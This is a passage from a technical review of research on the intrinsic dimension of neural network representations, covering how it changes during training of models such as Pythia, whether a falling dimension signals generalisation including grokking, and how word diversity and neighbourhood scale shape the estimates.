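At about the same time, the models' scores on tests of reading comprehension, science and everyday reasoning began to improve. Lee and colleagues treat the change in ID as a sign that the models were acquiring linguistic ability. The timing is only approximate, because Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000. Many other things also change at this point in training. For example, the learning rate is still rising during the dip, since at Pythia-2.8B's batch size of about 2.1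 million tokens, the 3-billion-token warm-up ends near step 1,430. The earlier study found no relation between warm-up and the later rise and decline in ID, but that does not rule out an effect on this dip.

### Linear and nonlinear dimension during training

Lee and colleagues built their sentences to test what affects the ID. Each sentence has 17 words, 12 of which are each drawn from a separate list of 50, such as nationalities, jobs or animals. In the least restricted set, the 12 words vary independently. In the most restricted set, they come in fixed groups of four, which leaves three independent choices. Individual words are equally frequent in both sets. For comparison, the researchers also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary.

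Before training, the free sentences had a higher ID than the restricted ones, whether shuffled or not, so even random weights carry some of the input's variety into the representations. Around step 1,000, when the models began to do better on language tasks, this difference almost vanished for the shuffled sentences, which means the ID now reflected little of the variety of meaningless word sequences. For the ordinary sentences, the difference persisted and settled at about 25 in all model sizes.

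The linear dimension, which Lee and colleagues measured as the number of principal components that explain 99 percent of the variance, also changed abruptly around step 1,000, but it continued to distinguish free from restricted sentences after shuffling. In the finished models, shuffling lowered the ID and raised the linear dimension. Unlike the ID, the linear dimension also closely followed how well the file-compression program gzip could shrink the sentences, which depends only on their wording.

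Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension reflects the form of a text and the ID reflects its meaning. The experiment supports a difference of this kind, but shuffled sentences are also unlike anything in the training data, which Lee and colleagues suggest may prevent the models from combining the words. The ID is also not simply the number of independent choices in a sentence, since the two sets differ by nine choices but their IDs differ by about 25.

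Model width also affects the two measures differently. Across seven sizes of Pythia, the linear dimension on the Pile grew by about 0.8 for each coordinate added to the vectors, while the nonlinear ID stayed in the tens. Tracking the linear dimension during training therefore cannot replace tracking the ID, even when both change at the same checkpoint.

The studies agree that layers become less alike. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applies PCA to the feed-forward networks in public checkpoints from six language model families. Layers that start with similar linear dimensions diverge during training, in a pattern that depends on the model family. In an untrained Qwen2.5-3B, the linear dimension averaged 91 percent of the available width, and the middle layers did not stand out. After training, the linear dimension was a larger share of the width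 in the middle layers than in those at either end.

### From step 1,000 to the end of training

Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia-6.9B grew in all layers during training, and that its profile across layers became more peaked up to the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. Their results show no sign that the middle layers compress before training ends, unlike the studies that found a late decline.

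*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* reports the same growth for this model and compares it with brain activity. Three people listened to 20 hours of English podcasts while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. For each layer at nine checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, the researchers trained a linear model to predict the scans from the network's vectors. They estimated the ID separately, on 10,000 passages of 20 words from the Pile, with five random samples.

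The ID and the accuracy of the brain predictions grew at similar rates, with a correlation of 0.94 across all layers and checkpoints. This alone is weak evidence of a connection, because many properties of a network improve together during training. The position of the peaks is more informative. The layer with the highest ID changed during training and settled at layer 13, which was also the best layer for predicting brain activity. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it alone cannot have determined the position of the peak.

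The researchers picked a plateau separately for each checkpoint, so the scale changed along the way.

| Checkpoints | Neighbours compared |
|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 and 2,000 | 16th and 32nd |
| Steps 3,000 and 4,000 | 64th and 128th |
| Steps 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 | 32nd and 64th |
| Steps 64,000 and 143,000 | 16th and 32nd |

If the estimate falls with larger neighbourhoods, as it did in ResNet152, the values at steps 3,000 and 4,000 are too low relative to the rest, and some of the growth after them is an artefact. But the first two and last two checkpoints have the same scale, so the overall growth does not depend on the changes in between.

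### A trajectory from the model's predictions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, also followed Pythia from its earliest checkpoints, but they measured the dimension of the model's next-token predictions instead of a layer's representations. Each position in a text gives a vector of log-probabilities, with one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for Pythia. The model computes this vector from the last layer's representation, but distances between predictions need not match distances between representations, so the two sets of vectors can have different estimated dimensions.

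Their points also come from successive positions in one text, not from separate passages. They used the 60 longest articles of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cut to 20,000 tokens each, and averaged the results. They estimated the correlation dimension as the slope of the correlation integral, fitted over a range from the ten closest pairs to roughly the 10,000 closest. Even at the upper end of this range, a position has on average only one other position within that distance, so the scale is about as small as TwoNN's.

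The dimension first dropped rapidly, then rose, and finally declined slowly. Du and Tanaka-Ishii attribute the drop to the model learning which token tends to follow which, the rise to using longer stretches of context, and the decline to compressing that context. Prediction error fell throughout, so it did not reflect these changes in direction. Only Pythia had checkpoints early enough to show all three stages, but two sizes of OpenLLaMA and the model Amber-7B also showed the final decline.

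An experiment on trained models supports this explanation. Du and Tanaka-Ishii limited how many previous tokens three models could use. The dimension was about 3 with very short contexts, rose to about 8 with 32 tokens, and fell to around 6.5 with longer ones. Giving a trained model more context thus reproduces the rise and decline seen during training, as the explanation predicts, but this does not prove that training follows the same path.

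The two smallest Pythia models in the study, with 14 million and 160 million parameters, departed from the pattern. Near the end of training, their dimension suddenly rose to around 8, and they became worse at repeating a sequence of symbols from the prompt. Lee and colleagues also found that a few of the 160-million-parameter model's coordinates have such large values that, for shuffled text, fewer than 50 principal components covered 99 percent of the variance in its middle layers. Nobody has shown that these unusually large values are related to the changes late in training.

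### Where the trajectories agree and conflict

| Study | Points in the cloud | Neighbours used | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo, ResNet152 | one per image | 2nd and 4th | rise | fall towards the output |
| Doimo, Image GPT | one per image | 2nd and 4th | first peak forms | second peak forms |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | pooled tokens | 1st and 2nd | rise | fall in the average |
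| Wang and colleagues | pooled tokens | 1st and 2nd | rise in most layers | fall in deep layers |
| Lee and colleagues | last tokens | 1st and 2nd | sharp drop | layers move apart |
| *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* | last tokens | 16th and 32nd to 64th and 128th | rise from step 1,000 | further rise |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii | predictions within a text | closest pairs | drop, then rise | slow fall in most models |

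The early drop and the early rise need not contradict each other. If the ID reaches its minimum near step 1,000, measurements that start there will show only the rise. One epoch of ResNet152 takes about 4,700 updates, and the first Image GPT checkpoint after the start is at iteration 130,000, so the measurements of both models could have missed a similar drop. For Pythia, Du and Tanaka-Ishii's three stages would combine the drop that Lee and colleagues found with the rise and fall that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in their average. But these studies measured different vectors, so the match is suggestive at best.

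The late decline is harder to reconcile, since it appears in Pythia-2.8B but not in Pythia-6.9B. The models differ in size, but the studies also used different methods. In language models, both studies of layer representations that found a late decline pooled token vectors and used the two nearest neighbours. The two that found growth to the end used last-token vectors and mostly much larger neighbourhoods. Lee and colleagues used last-token vectors with the nearest neighbours, and they describe the layers' dimensions diverging, not a general decline. The choice of vectors may therefore matter more than the neighbourhood size, but confirming this would require estimates from both kinds of vectors at the same checkpoints.

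"Expansion, then compression" therefore describes the layers near a classifier's output and some averages in language models, but not the late layers of Image GPT, the early layers of the mixture-of-experts model, or the last-token vectors of Pythia-6.9B.

None of these studies reports its whole trajectory at several fixed scales. Recanatesi and colleagues come closest, reporting a small and a large scale, but only before and after training. This matters because high estimates can fall most as neighbourhoods grow, as in ResNet152. At a larger scale, the early rise would probably look smaller, and a slight late decline might disappear. Reporting several scales would take little extra computation, since the brain-prediction study already computed a scale curve at every checkpoint to choose its plateaus.

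## Does a falling dimension signal generalisation?

A network generalises if it performs well on inputs it did not see during training. Since 2018, several research groups have found that networks that generalise well tend to have a low ID in their last layers. Researchers can detect a fall in ID during training without any test data, but it is an unreliable sign of generalisation because some networks get worse while their ID keeps falling. It also gives little advance warning, since the fall usually happens at the same time as the improvement in generalisation.

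### Early evidence from image classifiers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues compared the ID of the last hidden layer with the test error of their 14 ImageNet classifiers. An error meant that the right category was not among a network's five best guesses. The correlation between ID and error was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 across the five ResNets. They computed the ID from training images alone, so it predicted test performance without any test images. Their small digit network trained on shuffled labels fits the same pattern, as its ID stayed high all the way to the output.

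The 14 classifiers differ in depth and design, which could affect both the ID and the error. Ansuini and colleagues therefore trained a single design, VGG-16, 50 times on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Across these runs, the correlation between ID and accuracy was −0.003, which they attribute to the small differences in accuracy. The ID could thus be used to tell better designs from worse ones, but not to compare runs of the same design.

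A year earlier, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) had tracked the ID during training in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, either with correct labels or with 40 percent of the labels replaced by wrong ones. They applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to the second-to-last layer, using ten batches of 128 test images. With correct labels, the ID fell, then levelled off as test accuracy did. With wrong labels mixed in, the ID fell at first while test accuracy rose, then climbed as the network memorised the wrong labels and test accuracy dropped.

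Ma and colleagues suggest why the dimension climbs. To fit a wrong label, the network has to move an image's vector in among the vectors of another category. The vector doesn't fit the pattern of its new neighbours, so the data around it appear to vary in more directions.

A rise in ID doesn't always mean overfitting, in which a network improves on its training data at the expense of new data. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Ansuini and colleagues saw the ID of the last hidden layer drop early and then slowly increase, even though the network hardly overfit.

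A falling ID doesn't always signal better generalisation either. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers with different amounts of regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The more they regularised, the lower the last layer's ID became. Up to a point, accuracy also improved on validation data, which the network doesn't train on. Beyond that point, validation accuracy fell while the ID kept falling and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

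The heavily regularised networks also had a lower peak ID in their early layers. Brown and colleagues think these layers no longer extracted enough features from the images. Validation accuracy was highest in networks with a large ratio of peak ID to last-layer ID, so last-layer ID alone doesn't fully indicate how well a network generalises.

### Fine-tuning lowers the dimension of familiar text

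*Less is More* tests the idea on language models in four experiments, using the mean of the local TwoNN estimates in the last layer. The first experiment fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, for five epochs on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of task-oriented dialogues between people. The researchers then compared the local IDs for held-out MultiWOZ dialogues, Wikipedia text and Reddit comments before and after fine-tuning.

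The ID fell clearly on MultiWOZ but hardly changed on Reddit and Wikipedia. The standardised difference (the change in the mean divided by the spread of the estimates across tokens) was 1.19 for MultiWOZ, 0.08 for Reddit and 0.1 for Wikipedia. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on Reddit comments instead, the ID fell on Reddit text and stayed almost the same on two dialogue collections. The fall was visible in all layers.

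Fine-tuning on one dataset can also change the ID on others. After the text generator GPT-2-medium was fine-tuned on Wikipedia, its ID fell on Wikipedia but rose on MultiWOZ and Reddit.

The paper suggests that such shifts could help detect which data a model has trained on. However, the ID fell about as much on held-out dialogues as on the training dialogues, so it can indicate that a kind of text is familiar to the model, but probably not whether a particular dialogue was in the training set. This experiment also did not measure the models' performance, so on its own it does not connect ID to generalisation.

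### Grokking

Some networks reach perfect accuracy on their training data but perform poorly on new data for thousands more steps, then improve rapidly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. It is a good test of whether a falling dimension signals generalisation, because training accuracy is already perfect and can't be used to detect the improvement.

The second experiment in *Less is More* used addition modulo 197, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 197. For example, 155 + 88 = 243, which gives 46. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with 128 coordinates per vector on 10 to 50 percent of the 38,809 possible sums and tested it on the rest. They used five training seeds for each percentage and estimated the ID on the training sums.

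All the networks soon memorised their training sums, and the ID rose over the first few thousand steps. Networks trained on 10 or 15 percent of the sums did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and their ID stayed high. For networks trained on larger shares, validation accuracy eventually rose to nearly 100 percent and the ID dropped. The ID of the training data therefore showed which networks had generalised, although all of them had near-perfect training accuracy.

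In the paper's abstract, the ID "predicts" grokking, but in the results section its drop "coincides" with the rise in validation accuracy. An appendix confirms that the two coincide in individual seeds, even though their timing varied greatly between seeds. The ID can therefore stand in for a measurement of accuracy on held-out sums, but the experiment doesn't show that it can predict grokking before it starts.

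*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment with moduli 113, 149 and 197 and five seeds per setting, but estimated the ID on the test sums instead of the training sums. The ID rose to about 20–25 while the network memorised and dropped to about 5 when the network generalised. Checkpoints were saved every 500 steps, so the experiment could not have shown whether the ID fell less than 500 steps before generalisation.

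They also found a likely reason for the low final value. Addition modulo 197 is cyclic, because adding 1 to 196 gives 0, and during grokking the vectors for the numbers formed a pronounced loop. A loop is one-dimensional, and it can give the sums a simple structure too. Most tasks have no such compact solution, so the drop may be much less clear on them.

Brown and colleagues had already seen the ID drop during grokking in 2022. They trained 16 small transformers on modular division with different amounts of data and weight decay. The lowest ID averaged 8.53 in the networks that generalised and 16.16 in those that did not within 40,000 steps. In some networks that generalised late, the ID jumped at the start of grokking before falling below its earlier level, so the jump could be misread as a bad sign.

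Other measures of dimension change at different times. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tracked the participation ratio, a linear measure, in feed-forward networks, which have no attention. In the deepest hidden layer, the ratio fell below half its initial value long before the network generalised. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked another linear measure, the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which reflects how many directions the learned vectors of the input symbols use. When feed-forward networks generalised, this rank was still three to five times its final value.

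| Study | Network | Quantity | When it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | transformer | ID, validation data | as accuracy rises, sometimes after a jump |
| *Less is More* | transformer | mean local ID, training data | as accuracy rises |
| Tang and colleagues | transformer | mean local ID, test data | as accuracy rises |
| Kazanskii | feed-forward | participation ratio, deepest hidden layer | halves by step 15,000–25,000; accuracy rises at 250,000–500,000 |
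| Truong | feed-forward | effective rank, input embeddings | settles at least 10,000 steps after accuracy rises |

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing a sharp drop in dimension before or around the onset of grokking. The early drop comes from Kazanskii's linear measure, and all three studies that used TwoNN found the drop around the onset. Even Kazanskii's early drop would be a poor forecast, since it comes more than 200,000 steps before grokking. Kazanskii also describes a sharp collapse close to grokking, so the lead time depends on which drop one counts.

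The network's design also affects when the dimension falls. Truong compared two transformers that differed only in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. By the time of grokking, effective rank had completed 87 percent of its fall in the network without layer normalisation, but only 25 percent in the network with it. Measuring only at grokking can therefore give a wrong impression of the final network.

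### Levelling off and overfitting

The third experiment in *Less is More* uses TripPy-R, a system that tracks what a user wants during a conversation, such as the price range of a hotel. The researchers trained it on MultiWOZ for 20 epochs with six seeds. They measured the local ID of its RoBERTa component after every epoch, along with the loss (the error that training minimises) and joint goal accuracy (the share of dialogue turns for which the system gets the user's whole request right).

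Validation loss reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches and then rose, but validation accuracy kept improving until about batch 25,000, so stopping training at the lowest loss would have been too early. On both training and validation data, the ID fell while validation accuracy improved and levelled off at about the same time.

The learning rate's decay towards zero is unlikely to fully explain why the ID levels off, although it has this effect on many quantities towards the end of training. In longer runs of 50 epochs, the ID levelled off after about 20, when more than half of the schedule remained.

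In the fourth experiment, the researchers trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to assign one of seven emotion labels to dialogue utterances. They deliberately left out features that help with rare emotions, such as the dialogue history. Over four training seeds, the mean local ID fell from about 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 by the end of the eighth epoch. Validation loss rose strongly after the first epoch, so the lowest ID coincided with the lowest validation loss.

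The classifier's results on the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, were more mixed. The version of the score that gives common emotions more weight declined after the second epoch. The version that weights all emotions equally kept improving for about three epochs and then levelled off, so the classifier got better at rare emotions while its ID was rising. Stopping training at the lowest ID would have missed this improvement.

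The last two experiments therefore support different readings of the ID. In the dialogue system, the ID tracked accuracy and kept falling while the validation loss rose. In the emotion classifier, the ID rose with the validation loss, even though one measure of accuracy was still improving. Someone using the ID on a new task would not know in advance whether it will follow loss or accuracy.

### Comparing finished models

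Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of image models in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They related the ID of each model's representations to its accuracy on ImageNet, its agreement with the most accurate model, and its agreement with the human brain. They measured agreement between the two image models by how well a linear model could predict each one's vectors from the other's. They measured agreement with the brain by how well a model's vectors predicted brain scans of people looking at the same photographs.

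The main analysis covered ConvNeXt models, a family of image networks. Using the Levina–Bickel estimator with 100 neighbours, Yu and colleagues found that lower ID was associated with higher accuracy and closer agreement of both kinds. The relationships were weaker but still significant when they pooled 51 models from four families.

Yu and colleagues then varied the neighbourhood size. The correlations were strongest in small neighbourhoods and weakened, sometimes changing sign, in large ones. They also took one photograph and its 1,000 nearest neighbours in each model and estimated the group's ID. This ID again correlated with accuracy and agreement, more strongly and consistently than the ID of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. They conclude that local rather than global geometry matters.

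The evidence on brains fits this conclusion less well. For the pooled models, Yu and colleagues used the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best in the earlier analysis. The size was 50 for accuracy and for agreement between models, but 1,000 for agreement with the brain, and 1,000 neighbours are hardly local in a set of several thousand photographs. Choosing the best size also makes a correlation look stronger than it would at a size fixed beforehand. An appendix describes the correlation between ID and brain agreement as positive for all eight participants, the opposite of what the main text reports.

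Larger models and more training data could each cause both a lower ID and better accuracy. Across ConvNeXt models, the ID had a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and larger models were more accurate. Models trained on larger datasets also had lower IDs and better accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that a lower ID helps to explain the benefits of scale, but it could equally be a by-product of scale that does not improve accuracy. Comparing models of the same size trained on the same data would help to decide between these explanations. The 50 runs of VGG-16 are a small test of this kind, and the relationship between ID and accuracy disappeared in them.

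Joshi and colleagues found that Llama language models with a lower last-layer ID tended to answer multiple-choice questions more accurately. They call the ID a weak proxy for generalisation.

*Less is More* warns against comparing the absolute values of its mean local ID between architectures, because they depend on how researchers sample tokens and choose neighbourhoods. It recommends measuring the change from each model's own starting value instead. Using the same settings for every model removes only part of the problem. Architectures stretch their representations differently, so the same number of neighbours can reveal directions in one network that it misses in another. The scale curves of two models may then cross, and the model with the lower ID at 50 neighbours may have the higher one at 1,000. Yu and colleagues found changes of sign which show that rankings do depend on neighbourhood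 size.

### Cause or by-product?

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a low ID might help generalisation. A sample of a given size covers a low-dimensional region more densely than a high-dimensional one, so the training examples represent new inputs better. The resulting upper bound on the gap between training and test error depends on the ID and on how much the later layers can magnify small differences between representations. At the last layer, the ID is the dominant term in the bound.

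A small generalisation gap does not guarantee good performance, however, because the representations also need enough dimensions to encode the correct outputs. A network that maps every input to the same point has an ID of zero and performs about as badly on its training data as on new data.

This is easiest to see in regression, where a network predicts continuous quantities instead of categories. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compared the ID of a network's predictions with the ID of the correct values. Test error was low when the two IDs were about equal and higher when the predictions had the lower ID. If the correct values vary in three independent directions and the predictions in only two, the predictions must miss some of the variation.

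Testing whether dimension has a causal effect on generalisation requires changing the dimension and observing the result. Kazanskii did this by adding a penalty during training. The penalty at each hidden layer is the total variance outside the first d* principal components, where d* is a target number of dimensions. In the feed-forward networks, the penalty started after step 2,000 so that they could fit the training data first.

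On addition modulo 97, the penalty brought grokking forward from step 362,100 to step 6,900 on average, a speed-up of about 52 times. The speed-up was only twofold in transformers, which generalised sooner even without the penalty. Two other tasks gave similar results. Starting the penalty too early or too late made it less effective.

This is the strongest evidence that dimension plays a causal role, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a low dimension. Kazanskii tested targets from 2 to 64 dimensions in layers with 128 coordinates, and the largest target worked best. With targets of 8 or fewer, grokking was slower and less predictable. The penalty is also a form of regularisation, and stronger weight decay is already known to make grokking happen earlier. Kazanskii does not claim that dimension is the only cause. The penalty acts on the linear dimension, so a similar experiment on the nonlinear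 ID is still missing.

Outside grokking, a model can improve without its ID falling. The ID of Pythia-6.9B rose until the end of training as its vectors became better at predicting brain activity. In the two smallest Pythia models, however, performance worsened as the dimension of their predictions rose late in training.

### What the ID adds to a validation set

If a researcher has labelled validation data, measuring accuracy directly is simpler and more reliable than tracking the ID. In the dialogue experiment, the ID was a better guide than the validation loss, but validation accuracy, computed from the same labels, kept rising and so led to the right decision without the ID. The ID also takes more computation. In *Less is More*, computing the vectors for one estimate on a typical language dataset took about 10 minutes on a graphics processor, and estimating the dimensions took another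 20 minutes. The paper does not test whether a stopping rule based on the ID would select better checkpoints than one based on validation accuracy.

The ID is more useful when labels are missing or unreliable. If 40 percent of the training labels are wrong, held-out labels from the same collection will be wrong just as often. Ma and colleagues built a training method for this situation. It monitors the ID and changes the loss function when the ID stops falling and starts to rise, to keep the network from memorising the wrong labels. They report that the method tolerates large shares of wrong labels on four image collections.

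Labels may also not exist yet, since self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled data and their developers may not know what tasks others will use them for. *IdEst* (2026) proposes using the estimated ID to judge such networks' representations without labels, but uses a different estimator because of the limitations of the standard ones. This use requires comparing finished models, and differences in architecture and neighbourhood size can distort the ranking.

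## How does the make-up of the data change the curve?

Whether nouns or prepositions have the higher ID can depend on how many different words are sampled. In the language model Qwen3-8B, nouns appear to have a higher ID than prepositions in almost every layer, but the samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 25 nouns with 25 prepositions, using 400 samples of each word, the prepositions had the higher ID.

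A dataset's lexical diversity is the number of different words in it. Osman and colleagues show that greater diversity can lower or raise the estimated ID, depending on the neighbourhood scale, and derive a rule for where the effect changes direction.

### From one noun to ten thousand

The samples come from English Wikipedia. Each has three complete sentences and the start of a fourth, which stops right after a noun, so the noun is the last word the model processes. The researchers saved the noun's vector at every layer. They used only nouns that occur at least 300 times in their corpus and that a tagging program labels as nouns at least 80 percent of the time.

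They built eleven datasets of 10,000 samples each. In one, every sample ends in the same noun, and in another, each ends in a different noun. The other nine use between 25 and 5,000 different final nouns, with each noun equally frequent within its dataset. The text before the noun varies in every dataset, so only the diversity of the final nouns changes between datasets.

For each dataset, Osman and colleagues drew four independent sets of samples and ran Gride at six scales, with k (the rank of the farther neighbour) doubling from 16 to 512. The estimates hardly differed between the four draws, but all four used the same nouns, so this doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of nouns.

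At every scale, the datasets with few nouns had a low ID in all layers, and adding nouns lowered it further. The datasets with many nouns had a high ID, and adding nouns raised it until it levelled off. At each scale, one dataset between these two groups had a low ID in the early layers that rose to the high group's level by the last layers. This dataset had fewer nouns at larger scales.

### Counting the neighbours

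The explanation assumes that vectors of the same word in different contexts lie closer to each other than to vectors of other words. Each word then forms its own cluster. If N samples contain n equally frequent words, each cluster has m = N/n points, so every point has m − 1 neighbours that share its word.

Gride compares the distances to the (k/2)-th and k-th neighbours. If k is less than m, both neighbours can belong to the same word as the point. In this case, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime, the estimate describes how one word's vector varies with its context. If k is at least 2m, even the (k/2)-th neighbour must belong to another word. In this global regime, the estimate describes how different words are arranged relative to each other. If k is at least m but less than 2m, the nearer neighbour can still share the point's word but the farther one cannot, so the estimate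 mixes the two kinds of geometry.

The transition begins at k = m. Since m = N/n, this means that

n = N/k

With 10,000 samples and k = 128, the transition begins at about 78 nouns. With 50 nouns, each has 200 samples, so a point's 64th and 128th neighbours can both share its noun. With 100 nouns, each has 100 samples, so only the 64th neighbour can. With 250 nouns, each has 40 samples, so neither can.

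At each of the six scales, exactly one of the eleven datasets falls within the range where the estimate is mixed.

| Scale (k) | Transition begins | Transition ends | Dataset in between | Samples per noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 nouns | 1,250 nouns | 1,000 nouns | 10 |
| 32 | 313 | 625 | 500 | 20 |
| 64 | 156 | 313 | 250 | 40 |
| 128 | 78 | 156 | 100 | 100 |
| 256 | 39 | 78 | 50 | 200 |
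| 512 | 20 | 39 | 25 | 400 |

If the rule is right, the position of the transition should depend only on the ratio k/m. Osman and colleagues tested this by plotting ID against k/m in layers 5, 21, 30 and 36 of Qwen3-8B. The curves for all six scales coincided and rose through the predicted point, although the match was noisier in the last layer, 36. The prediction has no parameters that could be adjusted to fit the data.

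### Why the effect of diversity reverses

A dataset with fewer nouns has more samples of each. Osman and colleagues conjecture that this raises the ID in the local regime, because a larger cluster of samples of one noun reveals more of the directions in which context can move the word's vector.

Another possible explanation is that neighbourhoods extend past the edges of a small cluster more often, which lowers the estimate. At k = 16, the neighbourhood takes in 0.16 percent of a cluster of 10,000 points but 4 percent of a cluster of 400. If the cluster is ten-dimensional, the scaling rule puts the 16th neighbour at about 53 percent of the distance to the farthest point in the large cluster and at about 72 percent in the small one. The coinciding curves support this explanation. They imply that 64 neighbours out of 400 samples give about the same ID as 16 out of 100, so the estimate depends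 on the share of the cluster that the neighbourhood covers rather than the number of samples in it.

In the global regime, more nouns give a higher ID, probably because vectors of different nouns spread out in more independent directions. The increase levels off because the neighbourhoods soon consist almost entirely of other words. A point has only m − 1 neighbours that share its word, so the share of its k nearest neighbours that belong to other words is at least

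ρ = 1 − (m − 1)/k, or zero if this is negative

The dataset of 2,500 nouns has four samples of each, so at k = 512 the share of a sample's neighbours that come from other nouns is at least 1 − 3/512, or 99.4 percent. With 5,000 nouns and two samples of each, it is at least 1 − 1/512, or 99.8 percent. The ID curves of these two datasets were almost indistinguishable in every layer.

### Do vectors of the same word form clusters?

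Earlier work gives some support to the idea that a point's nearest neighbours share its word. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared vectors from ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 by the angle between them. Vectors of the same word in different sentences were more similar on average than vectors of different words, though less so in the upper layers. An average does not guarantee that the nearest neighbours share a word, however, so Osman and colleagues checked this directly.

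For each point, they took its m − 1 nearest neighbours and computed the fraction that had the same word. This same-word fraction is 1 if the clusters are perfectly separate. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, it was close to 1 for all the datasets they checked. In the last layers, it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the datasets with the most nouns. This is still far above chance, since with 5,000 nouns, for example, a random neighbour would share the point's word only about once in several thousand cases.

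The formula for the transition gives an upper limit on the local regime. When k is at least m, at least one of the k nearest neighbours must belong to another word, however the points are arranged. Some neighbours may belong to other words even at smaller k if the clusters overlap, as they do in the late layers. To tell which regime an estimate belongs to, researchers need to measure the same-word fraction as well as count the samples.

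The transition appeared at the predicted point in all eight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It also appeared when the final words were a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns, and when Osman and colleagues replaced Gride with the Levina–Bickel estimator. They did not test larger models, other languages or text from outside Wikipedia.

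Their datasets are also more regular than ordinary text, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. If 5 percent of 10,000 passages end in "the", its 500 vectors are in the local regime at k = 128, while the vectors for a word that ends only three passages are in the global regime. A single estimate for ordinary text averages over both regimes.

### The middle peak and the late peak

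Earlier studies of language models found that the ID peaks in the middle layers. Osman and colleagues found this peak at all their scales and in both regimes, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of how often words repeat. In the local regime, the neighbours share the same final noun, so the peak there must come from differences in context. This fits Cheng and colleagues' view that the middle layers combine words into a representation of the whole passage. Osman and colleagues call the structure "fractal-like" because the same profile appears in narrow and wide neighbourhoods.

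The dataset in the transition had a second, sharper peak in the last layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the transition. In the early layers, the nearer neighbour lies inside the word's cluster and the farther one outside it. The gap around the cluster makes the ratio of their distances large, which lowers the estimated ID. In the last layers, the clusters overlap, so more of the neighbours belong to other words and the estimate rises towards the high values of the global regime.

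Word frequencies are so uneven that some words are in the transition at any scale. These words could contribute to the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues and Baroni and colleagues found in ordinary text. Osman and colleagues did not test this, but one way to do so would be to repeat the measurements on passages that all end in different words.

### What the comparison of nouns and prepositions means

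In the original comparison, each noun had about four samples on average and each preposition had more than 200. At k = 128, the noun estimate was therefore in the global regime while the preposition estimate came largely from the local one, so the two estimates measured different things. In the matched comparison, each word had 400 samples, so both estimates were in the local regime.

The reversal therefore shows that context changes a single preposition's vector in more independent ways than a single noun's. Ethayarajh found something similar in older models, where function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the least consistent vectors across contexts. The reversal does not show that nouns as a class span fewer dimensions than prepositions. Testing that would require a matched comparison in the global regime, for example with ten samples per word and k of at least 20.

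Other comparisons between word classes have the same problem. Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026), in *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, found that in BERT and GPT-2, nouns, verbs and other open-class words have higher-dimensional representations than short function words. They attribute the difference to the open-class words' richer meaning and more central role in the sentence. Osman and colleagues point out that the study did not isolate the effect of lexical diversity, which also differs between the classes.

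In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) compared word classes within single documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. They adapted ABIDE so that a word's neighbours could come from any class, then averaged over the words in each class. In the four models they tested, the ID of function words tended to rise and fall in earlier layers than that of content words. Vallisa and colleagues interpret this as the model computing how function words connect to the words around them.

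Even when neighbours can come from every class, the classes are still not comparable. "The" typically occurs dozens of times in a document of this length, while many nouns occur once or twice. In a small neighbourhood, a determiner's neighbours can therefore be other copies of the same word, while a noun's are usually different words. If the copies of "the" move apart in deeper layers, determiners shift from the local to the global regime, and their ID can change for that reason alone. In one model, ModernBERT, the ID of determiners fell sharply at layer 16, where their neighbours also changed abruptly.

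Static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, avoid the problem because no word can appear twice. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) applies PCA to equally large samples of such vectors from each word class. It reports that, among words seen 100 to 1,000 times, every class needed between 192 and 204 dimensions. Among more frequent words, nouns needed somewhat more than verbs, so matching the samples does not remove every difference. These are linear dimensions, not nonlinear IDs.

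### Comparing kinds of text

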